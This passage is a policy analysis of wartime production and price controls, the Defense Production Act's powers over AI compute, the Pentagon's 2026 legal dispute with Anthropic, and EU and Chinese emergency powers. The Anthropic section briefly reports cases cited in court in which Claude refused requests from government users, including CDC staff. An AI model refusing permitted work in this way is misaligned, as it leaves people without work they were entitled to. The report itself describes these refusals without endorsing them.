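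During the wartime mobilisation, the US government offered companies generous prices and took on most of the risk, and they rushed to take part. Critics had accused the aluminium maker Alcoa of expanding too slowly, but it began work on new plants once the government offered it contracts on these terms. Its production tripled between 1941 and 1943.

The timing is strong evidence against the claim that the plan itself produced the surge. It is weaker evidence against central control in general, because the board had pressed earlier for cuts to impossible programmes, and the rush for contracts had caused much of the confusion the board was trying to fix. The plan also did not solve every shortage. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves or motors, so the board began approving and freezing delivery schedules for critical parts. One version of this required so much paperwork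 that the board simplified it in February 1944. The plan ran to the end of the war, and the board closed in early November 1945.

### The price freeze

A separate body, the Office of Price Administration, controlled prices under an act of January 1942. It first set ceilings commodity by commodity, then in April 1942 ordered most sellers not to charge more than their own highest price in March. Officials could apply this rule quickly because they did not have to investigate anyone's costs. But two shops on one street could have different ceilings, and a new product had no March price. Roosevelt tightened the controls in April 1943, and the office also rationed goods such as petrol, meat and shoes.

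Official consumer prices rose by about 12% in the year before the freeze. They rose by about 8% in the following year, and by 7 or 8% in total over the next three years and two months. The price-control law lapsed at the end of June 1946, and by December prices had risen by 15%.

Some of the inflation was therefore only postponed. Rationing, wage controls, higher taxes and the public's willingness to save also did much to slow inflation, so the slowdown can't be credited to the price ceilings alone. Still, the delay was useful to a government that was buying so much of what the country made.

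The official figures also missed some of the price increase. In separate work on price controls, Hugh Rockoff describes butchers adding fat to hamburger and manufacturers selling smaller candy bars made with poorer ingredients. Clothing makers dropped their cheap lines and kept the expensive ones, which had better margins, so customers paid more even though the sellers broke no price ceiling. There were also illegal sales, especially of meat. In 1944 a committee under the economist Wesley Mitchell put the hidden increase at roughly three to five percentage points, which is sizeable but far too small to cancel the slowdown.

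### Executives on company pay

The War Production Board needed people who knew how factories worked, most of whom already had jobs. Companies lent it executives, who took a token dollar a year from the government and stayed on their employers' payroll. A Senate committee under Harry Truman criticised the practice in January 1942. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, replied that he could not organise production without these men.

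He did bar executives from deciding matters involving their own companies, and nobody could come straight from an industry to head the branch that dealt with it. *Defensive War* notes that the second rule left some branches under men who knew little about their industries. The board also consulted more than 750 industry committees, which could only advise. Their members saw no confidential information and could not be paid employees of trade associations. The agencies in charge of oil and the railways, by contrast, relied on the organised industries to run themselves.

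The rules did not end the suspicion. In March 1942 a businessman on the board's staff named Guthrie resigned because industries such as refrigerators, radios and carpets were converting to war work too slowly. The board's planning committee in effect agreed with him on the main points. After the outcry, the board issued many orders restricting civilian production, and many of the "business as usual" executives left. This episode is better evidence of industry influence than the mere presence of executives, because an insider identified particular delays and the board then changed course.

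The historian Paul Koistinen goes further, arguing that industry dominated the two agencies before the board and that giant corporations got the overwhelming share of contracts. Gropman accepts the point about contracts but asks where else the government could have turned in an emergency. His reply is a fair defence of hiring Alcoa to make aluminium, but it doesn't justify letting an executive from a refrigerator company decide when refrigerator production should stop.

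### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission had the strongest power on the scale, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private companies from owning fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The commission started work on 31 December 1946 and hired companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide to run its plants.

Private companies could still mine uranium ore, but in practice they could sell it only to the commission. In 1948, when ore was scarce, the commission announced guaranteed minimum prices and bonuses for new discoveries. Prospectors flocked to the Colorado Plateau, and within about ten years the country had more ore than the commission wanted. In 1958 it stopped promising to buy from newly developed deposits. Later it stretched its remaining purchases out to 1970, because the mines and mills that had grown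 up under its price guarantees depended on it to stay in business.

Some of that success came from work that harmed miners. The commission held that its safety powers began only when the ore left the mine. Radioactive gas in badly ventilated tunnels caused lung cancer among the miners, many of them Navajo. In 1990 Congress apologised and set up a compensation fund.

The commission also owned the plants that enriched uranium, raising the share of the fissile isotope until a reactor could use it. At first it leased nuclear fuel to power companies. A 1964 law let the companies own it, and from 1969 they could bring their own uranium and pay for enrichment by the "separative work unit", a measure of the effort involved. This unit was the nuclear industry's closest equivalent to a GPU-hour. The price was about $26 a unit in the late 1960s, and from 1970 the law tied it to the government's costs.

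The state's enrichment plants paid no taxes or dividends and could charge less than private ones, so no private company built a competing plant. Demand grew, and in 1974 the commission stopped taking new orders because it had promised all its capacity. Its price had covered the cost of the old plants but gave no one a reason to build another. The 1964 law also barred the commission from enriching foreign uranium for American reactors for as long as domestic mines needed protection. Officials could thus use their control of one step in the supply chain to protect companies at another.

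From 1954 companies could own reactors under licence. The commission both promoted nuclear power and decided whether each reactor was safe enough to run. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the commission's rules for environmental review made "a mockery" of the law. In 1972 and 1973 some of the commission's own safety experts disputed its standards for emergency cooling.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research, weapons and the enrichment plants went to another agency. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and the department now houses the Genesis Mission. The split removed the conflict between promotion and safety, but the state kept its monopoly on enrichment.

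### How far the analogy holds

Advocates of an AI programme often invoke this history. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay, proposes a national AGI consortium modelled partly on the War Production Board and partly on SEMATECH, a chip-research consortium founded in 1987. Companies would hold a majority on the new consortium's board, and the government would help with permits, infrastructure finance and purchase guarantees. If Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right that contracts did more than allotments to raise production in the 1940s, the finance and guarantees are the most promising part of the proposal.

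The Defense Production Act's powers to fix prices and requisition property lapsed in 1953, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. But federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still list the allotment as one of three types of allocation order.

Compute, like wartime steel, has few suppliers, so officials could enforce an allotment at a handful of cloud companies much as the board did at the mills. Both also come in units that officials can count. A cloud company could honour a ticket for a million GPU-hours, and an AI company could pass part of that ticket to a contractor.

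The resemblance weakens once officials have to decide how many hours of compute each company needs. A shipyard knew how much steel went into a ship, but experiments, which take up much of OpenAI's compute, have no such bill of materials. The team asking for more compute might not know how much it needs, and an official could not check.

Product change makes this harder. A ton of steel plate in 1945 was much like a ton in 1943, but a GPU-hour on a new chip can do several times the work of one on an old chip. Converting GPU-hours to a common unit helps only while officials keep the conversion rates up to date. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to get from announcement to full operation. At its recent rate of growth, OpenAI's compute would multiply by about 2.6 in that time, so an allotment based on the company's use at the start would be badly out of date when it took effect.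 A price freeze would face the same problem that the Office of Price Administration had with new products, because each new generation of chips has no earlier price to freeze.

The chip supply is also global. The War Production Board could order an American steel mill to make plate instead of rails, but a US body cannot give such an order to TSMC in Taiwan. It could only allocate the chips that reached the country. If it set rents too low or took too large a share for the government, cloud companies could build their next data centres abroad.

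The two wartime boards closed within months of victory because the emergency was clearly over. A body set up to stay ahead of China would have no such clear end point. The Atomic Energy Commission is the closer precedent, since it began as the Cold War did and lasted 28 years, until Congress broke it up. The *Hamiltonian Journal* essay proposes that Congress renew its consortium every five years. But it also recommends spreading the benefits across enough states and universities to build a lasting coalition in Congress, and members who depend on that money would have good reason to renew the consortium even if the country no longer needed it.

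## What can the US government lawfully order AI companies to do?

The Defense Production Act's price-fixing and seizure powers lapsed in 1953. The rest of the Act lets the president give defence orders priority, make companies accept those orders, allocate scarce goods, pay for new capacity and demand information. Congress wrote these powers for steel mills and tank factories. Most of them were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and it is uncertain whether Congress has extended them.

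To see what each power would mean in practice, suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 GPUs. An AI company rents 70,000 of them on a three-year contract, other businesses have contracts for 20,000, and customers rent the last 10,000 by the hour.

### Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

The main compulsory powers are in section 4511 of title 50 of the US Code, which lets the president require a company to perform a defence contract before any other. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government uses this power regularly, including for software and IT services. If the Pentagon placed a priority order with the cloud company for 15,000 GPUs for six months, the company would have to stop renting GPUs by the hour and take another 5,000 from its contract customers. Those customers could not win damages from it, because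 the Defense Production Act shields a company from liability for obeying an order.

The Commerce Department's rules have only two grades of priority, DO and DX, and DX orders go first. Orders of the same grade go by the delivery date they require. An official can attach a rating only to an order for an approved programme, which limits the kind of rating inflation that ruined the 1942 system. The programme need not be military, because the Act's definition of national defence also covers energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition to subsidise industries they favour.

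Section 4511 also lets the president require any company he finds capable of performing a defence contract to accept it. The cloud company could not refuse the Pentagon just because it preferred to serve the AI company. But unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a supplier may reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or for something it does not supply, so a company that rents out GPUs would not have to start designing them.

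The broadest power in the section is allocation, which covers "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. An allocation order can take one of three forms:

- A set-aside would make the cloud company keep, say, 20,000 GPUs free for priority orders that have not yet arrived.
- A directive would make it do something or stop doing it, such as renting GPUs to advertising companies.
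- An allotment would cap the number of GPU-hours available for a particular use.

The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, and redirected medical supplies under the Act during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that officials had barely used allocation since Korea. An order to allocate GPUs would therefore be largely untested legally.

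According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that defence needs cannot be met in another way without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

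The shortages at TSMC and the memory makers would help the president show that advanced GPUs are scarce. Whether the president could also show hardship would depend on how many GPUs the government wanted. If the armed forces needed 50,000 out of several million, they could get them with ordinary priority orders and few people would notice. A central AGI project that wanted most of the country's large clusters would easily meet the hardship test, because its own demand would cause the hardship.

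Government lawyers might also reasonably argue that they could ration GPU-hours without any findings, because the findings concern the control of a "material", while the allocation power covers services as well. A GPU is plainly a material, but an hour of its use looks more like a service. The cloud company could reasonably reply that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use.

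### Hoarding, money and information

Section 4512 bans hoarding of materials that the president has designated as scarce. Nobody may accumulate more of such a material than they reasonably need, or stockpile it to resell above the prevailing market price. Deliberate offenders face a fine of up to $10,000 (less than the price of one top GPU) or up to a year in prison.

The clearest case of hoarding would be a broker who bought up chips during a shortage to resell them. Officials would find it much harder to decide whether an AI company was hoarding. AI companies' needs grow so fast that one with 50,000 idle GPUs could say it would need them all by spring. A cloud company could say its chips were in boxes because the utility had not connected its building. Officials would need to know a lot about each company's plans to disprove such claims.

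Title III of the Act lets the president offer companies money, which they can decline. The president can make loans, guarantee private loans, pay subsidies, and buy goods or commit to buying them. A five-year commitment to buy GPU-hours at $2 each would work as a price floor for those hours, much like the guarantees the government has given some mineral producers.

Officials can spend only small sums, by the standards of AI, without going back to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix a single industrial shortfall need an act of Congress, although this requirement can be waived in an emergency. At IFP's cost estimate, $50 million would pay for about 4,200 H100s for a year, roughly a four-hundredth of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. Title III could pay for a small public cluster or help a maker of electrical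 transformers expand, but a frontier AI programme would need a large appropriation.

Title VII lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that made AI companies report on their training runs, their safety tests and their protection of model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Republicans called this overreach, and the order is no longer in force. But the power comes from the statute, so a president could use it again to find out how many GPUs the cloud company has and who rents them.

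### Why the president cannot fix the price of a GPU-hour

Under section 4514, no part of the Act may be read as allowing wage or price controls unless Congress has first authorised them by joint resolution. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and then get the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, so it is as hard to obtain as an ordinary law.

A president therefore cannot use the Act to stop the cloud company from charging more than $3 per GPU-hour. He also cannot get around the ban by allocating GPUs on the condition that their owner charges $3. The allocation power lets him attach conditions, but section 4514 governs how the whole Act is read, including the allocation power.

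Officials have some influence over what the government itself pays, because a supplier may not charge more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one. If the cloud company rents similar GPUs to others at $3, it has to rent them to the Pentagon at $3, even though the Pentagon might have paid $6 to be served first. The market still sets the $3 price, and the university group that cannot afford it gets no help from the rule, which doesn't cover prices between private parties.

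The government would need a new statute to set compute prices lawfully. President Nixon froze prices in 1971 under a law that expired in 1974, so later presidents cannot use it. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime price-control law because Congress had stated its purposes and told the administrator to set prices that were generally fair and equitable. The decision suggests that a compute law would need a similar standard. The law would also have to define compute precisely enough to make price limits enforceable, probably with separate ceilings for large and small clusters.

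### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For two years the Pentagon treated these terms as posing no security risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

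That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

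Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told all military contractors, suppliers and partners to end any commercial activity with the company.

Hegseth's order to contractors could have done Anthropic more harm than an allocation order. Anthropic's main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between the US military and one of their biggest AI customers. Hegseth would have gained control over Anthropic's access to GPUs through a law about buying safe equipment, without making any of the findings that the Defense Production Act requires.

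On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, wrote the four-page memo that justified them. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued five days later in two courts, because a company has to challenge designations under the two statutes in different courts.

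| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

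In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that section 3252 gave Hegseth no authority for the contractor boycott. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, and the main reason Michael gave in his memo was the company's increasingly hostile statements to the press.

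The D.C. Circuit was considering a law with a looser definition. It held that Anthropic had manipulated the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the definition depended on what the company did, regardless of its motives. Law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

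Because the statutes differ, both courts could be right about the designations. Their First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. One explanation is that Lin was judging much broader measures. A disagreement about weapons might explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but it does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

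Even so, some of the D.C. Circuit's evidence looks weak compared with Lin's account. The majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. Lin describes such refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version, and notes that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also relied on a dispute about an overseas operation, but Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

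Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to stop unrelated companies from buying Claude.

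Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the next contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress was worried about foreign saboteurs and did not mean to cover an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words indicated a different meaning.

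On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

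For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies can still use it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to disrupt contractors that rely on Anthropic.

### Could the Act have forced Anthropic to comply?

Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, so neither court ruled on whether the Act would have worked. Rozenshtein, writing the day after the ultimatum, distinguished two demands the Pentagon might have made.

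The milder demand was for the same Claude without the usage terms. The government could argue that this was an existing product under a new contract, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its terms were part of the service, that it sold Claude to nobody without them, and that a supplier may reject a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favors the government here.

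Lin's findings strengthen the government's case on this point. She found that the limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, so removing them would not have changed the model. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning weakens it. If Anthropic trains its restrictions into Claude, as that court held, deleting a contract clause would not stop the model from refusing. The Pentagon would have needed to make the more drastic demand that Anthropic retrain the model.

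Retraining looks much more like ordering a new product, because Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Emergency-management and homeland security officials have claimed that the Act can make companies supply things they do not normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item.

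Baker's point fits the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that a vague law gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine in striking down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. It poses little threat to an ordinary priority order for GPUs, because Congress plainly meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct industry, but it is a serious obstacle to an order that tells a company how to train its model.

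A dispute between Apple and the FBI offers a partial precedent. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had not granted that authority. The Pentagon's position would have been stronger because it would have had a statute about compelling production, while the FBI relied on a general law about court orders.

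An order to retrain Claude could raise a First Amendment problem. If a company's training decisions are expression, the order would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic curation as protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that idea should go. An order to drop the usage terms raises less of a speech problem, because a limit on what a customer does with a tool is mainly a term of sale.

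Retaliation is a separate problem that depends on whom the government targets and why. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue publicly for its restrictions, but did not rule that it had a constitutional right to keep them. An order imposed on every frontier developer through an ordinary process would be much harder to challenge as retaliation than one announced the day after a company's chief executive criticised the Pentagon.

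The Pentagon might not have needed to win in court, because uncertainty about the Act helps the government in negotiations even where its legal argument is weak. Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief, which most companies would prefer to avoid. Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before anyone tested the law.

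### Constitutional limits on orders and seizures

In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power to do so. Some statutes, including the original Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them.

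Courts usually apply the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. A priority order for 15,000 GPUs falls in the strongest category. An executive order capping GPU rents at $3 would fall in the weakest, because section 4514 requires Congress to approve price controls first.

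The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Anthropic's claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. A president has much more freedom to tell his own agencies what to buy than to give orders to private companies, such as the steel mills in *Youngstown*. Anthropic won on free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the statute, and a future company in its position would probably have to rely on the same grounds.

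The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. A priority order seldom raises a takings issue, because the government pays for the GPU-hours it receives. Seizing the cloud company's data centre would raise one, and would also require a new statute because the earlier requisition power has lapsed.

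A price ceiling is a harder case. In *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld wartime rent control, partly because the law did not force anyone to rent out their property. A cloud company under a ceiling of $3 could likewise stop renting out GPUs and use them itself. But if its costs were $4 and the government also compelled it to accept priority orders, it would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

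AI companies that rent their GPUs have the least protection. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer had a contract for steel plate at a below-market price, but lost that steel when the government requisitioned the mill's whole output of plate for 1918. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are in much the same position. If the government took over GPUs they rented, the owners would get paid, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have no claim against anyone.

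### Antitrust protection for companies that coordinate

Companies may want to coordinate among themselves, but rivals that agree to limit output or divide customers can break antitrust law even if they mean well. Section 4558 of the Defense Production Act offers a legal way to coordinate. If the president finds a threat to national defence, officials can bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement. A company later sued under antitrust law can defend itself by showing that it acted within the agreement and followed the rules.

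The protection applies only if the Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the FTC, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. A government official must chair the meetings, and someone must keep a full record. An agreement lasts at most five years. A company also loses the defence if it acted in order to break antitrust law.

In June 2026 Trump used this section of the Defense Production Act to let weapons makers work together on munitions shortages, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war* reports. The move had taken nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. For AI, a similar agreement might let ten cloud companies decide which of their sites get gas turbines first. Each company would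 have to reveal its construction plans to the others, and that kind of exchange worries antitrust enforcers.

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have no such defence unless officials put their meetings through the same procedure. Less formal conduct has already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

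Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, since rivals can reach the same opinion separately. The plaintiffs would need to show that the companies had committed to one another. A voluntary agreement under section 4558 could protect a future slowdown, but not anything the companies had already done. Officials would first have to decide that unsafe AI threatened national defence, and the current leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are more worried about falling behind.

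### Energy money, the reform bill and the expiry date

In 2026 the Trump administration mostly used the Act's financial powers on energy. In April the president signed several determinations that made energy projects eligible for Title III money. In one, he declared that the capacity to move, process, store and liquefy natural gas was essential to national defence. More gas could eventually help to power data centres, but the determination does not give them priority over other customers.

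The choice of projects soon became controversial. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest money was going to a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Republican support for a project does not show that officials chose it for political reasons, but the definition of national defence is so broad that almost any large energy project could qualify, which makes a political choice hard to detect.

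H.R. 7688, a bill in the House of Representatives, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 7688 would move many decisions about Title III from the president to agency officials and the manager of the Act's fund. It would also raise the limit on the fund's unspent balance from $750 million to $2 billion, and let purchases and subsidies exceed the threshold without an act of Congress.

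The bill would also restrict compulsory orders by letting the president use Title I, which contains the priority and allocation powers, only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under this rule, Hegseth could not have threatened Anthropic with the Act merely because contract talks had failed. But the president declares national emergencies himself, and dozens are usually in force, so a determined administration could probably find or declare a suitable one.

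It is less clear what law applies in December 2026. As of mid-August, most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September. Congress later passed a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) mentions several other programmes that will need an extension by then, but not the Defense Production Act. The pipeline money in October suggests that the administration thought its powers were still in force, but this is weak evidence because the Act lets the government keep paying for commitments it made before the expiry date.

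An extension matters most for the compulsory powers. Without one, the Pentagon could not place a new priority order for GPUs under the Act, and the president could not allocate them or demand information about them. The expiry date does not apply to the ban on price controls (section 4514) or the antitrust defence (section 4558), so both remain law even without an extension.

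## What can other governments lawfully order?

The Defense Production Act lets a US president put some orders ahead of others, but it doesn't allow price caps. China can quickly cap the price of almost anything it considers important, while India and South Korea can cap prices and also decide who gets scarce goods. The European Union can't cap what a company charges to rent out GPUs or decide who gets to rent them.

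To compare them, suppose an accident at TSMC halves the number of new GPUs reaching every country. The chips already in data centres keep running, but a cloud company that expected 40,000 new GPUs gets 20,000, and the market rent for a GPU rises from $3 to $6 an hour.

### The European Union

The EU's main power comes from its *Chips Act* (2023), and officials can use most of it only in a declared crisis. The European Commission, the EU's executive, needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that serious disruption has caused significant chip shortages. The shortages must also be harming the work of critical sectors, such as health, energy or defence, by keeping them from getting or repairing essential products. The Commission can then ask the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote, to activate a crisis stage for up to 12 months. At least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's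 population must agree.

A shortage that only delayed the next frontier model would fail this test. The accident at TSMC might pass it if banks or hospitals could not replace broken servers. *When Chips Run Short* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that a severe disruption at the dominant maker of leading-edge chips could arguably meet both conditions. The Act does not define terms such as "serious disruptions", so the Commission would have a lot of room to interpret them.

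During a crisis, the Commission can demand information from chip companies, buy chips on behalf of governments that ask it to, and issue priority orders. As in the United States, a priority order overrides a factory's other contracts and shields the company from claims for late delivery, but it can only benefit critical sectors and their suppliers. The Commission may not issue one if the factory can't make the product or the order would unreasonably burden the company.

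This power would produce almost no GPUs. It mainly covers new kinds of chip plants that have applied for a special legal status, and companies that accepted a duty to prioritise orders in return for subsidies. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace the 2023 law, acknowledges that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips. Four German projects whose owners recently agreed to prioritise orders in a shortage could not supply GPUs. They will make silicon carbide wafers, power transistors, measuring equipment and radiation sensors, according to TNOnline's *UE aprova 659 milhões de euros em ajuda estatal*.

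The Commission could not order a cloud company to rent its GPUs to a hospital, because the company is not a chip maker. The company might even benefit from a priority order itself, since the Act counts digital infrastructure as a critical sector. The Commission also could not cap the $6 rent, because the requirement to set a "fair and reasonable price" applies only to the priority orders it places.

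The Act could also bring the EU into conflict with the United States. A chip company established in the EU must tell the Commission if a foreign government gives it a priority order. If the foreign order seriously affects critical sectors during a crisis, the Commission can respond with an order of its own. GlobalFoundries, an American company that is expanding its Dresden plant with German aid (Jones Day's *EU Geopolitical Risk Update*), could then receive competing orders from the US government and the Commission for the same output.

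A second law, the European Union's 2024 regulation on internal market emergencies, covers many other goods but excludes semiconductors and electricity. A finished server is arguably not a semiconductor, so the Commission might be able to ask a server maker to serve hospitals first, but it must tell the company that it is free to refuse. A company that accepts and then deliberately fails to deliver risks a fine of up to €100,000. These requests apply only to goods, so they would not cover GPU-hours, which are a service.

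Chips Act 2.0 would keep the 2023 Act's crisis test but extend priority orders to makers of equipment and materials, packaging companies and some designers. It would also let the Commission demand information as soon as it learned of a serious risk, without waiting for the Council. The Commission could demand this from any company in the chip supply chain that sells in the EU, including Nvidia, though Freshfields puts the maximum fine for a misleading answer at €300,000.

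The European Parliament and national governments hope to agree on Chips Act 2.0 by the second quarter of 2027, according to APA-OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The Commission expects pilot production at the EU's first leading-edge plant between 2030 and 2033, so a priority order for European-made AI chips is years away.

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and to reduce reliance on three foreign companies that control over 70% of the European cloud market. Its stated aims do not include rationing compute or capping its price.

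The Council has never activated the crisis stage, and a national government acted instead in the most serious recent dispute. In September 2025 the Netherlands used its Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time, giving itself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

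Some national governments can also fix prices. French law allows the government to cap prices by decree for up to six months in a crisis, as it did for hand sanitiser in March 2020. A cap on GPU rents in Europe would therefore be more likely to come from the French government than from the EU.

### China

China's Price Law, in force since 1998, leaves most prices to the market. The state sets or guides a limited number of prices, such as those of public utilities and natural monopolies. A guided price usually consists of a benchmark and a range within which sellers may set their own prices. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency, draws up the central list of these prices, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves it. The 2020 list covers items such as electricity transmission and gas pipelines, but not GPU rentals.

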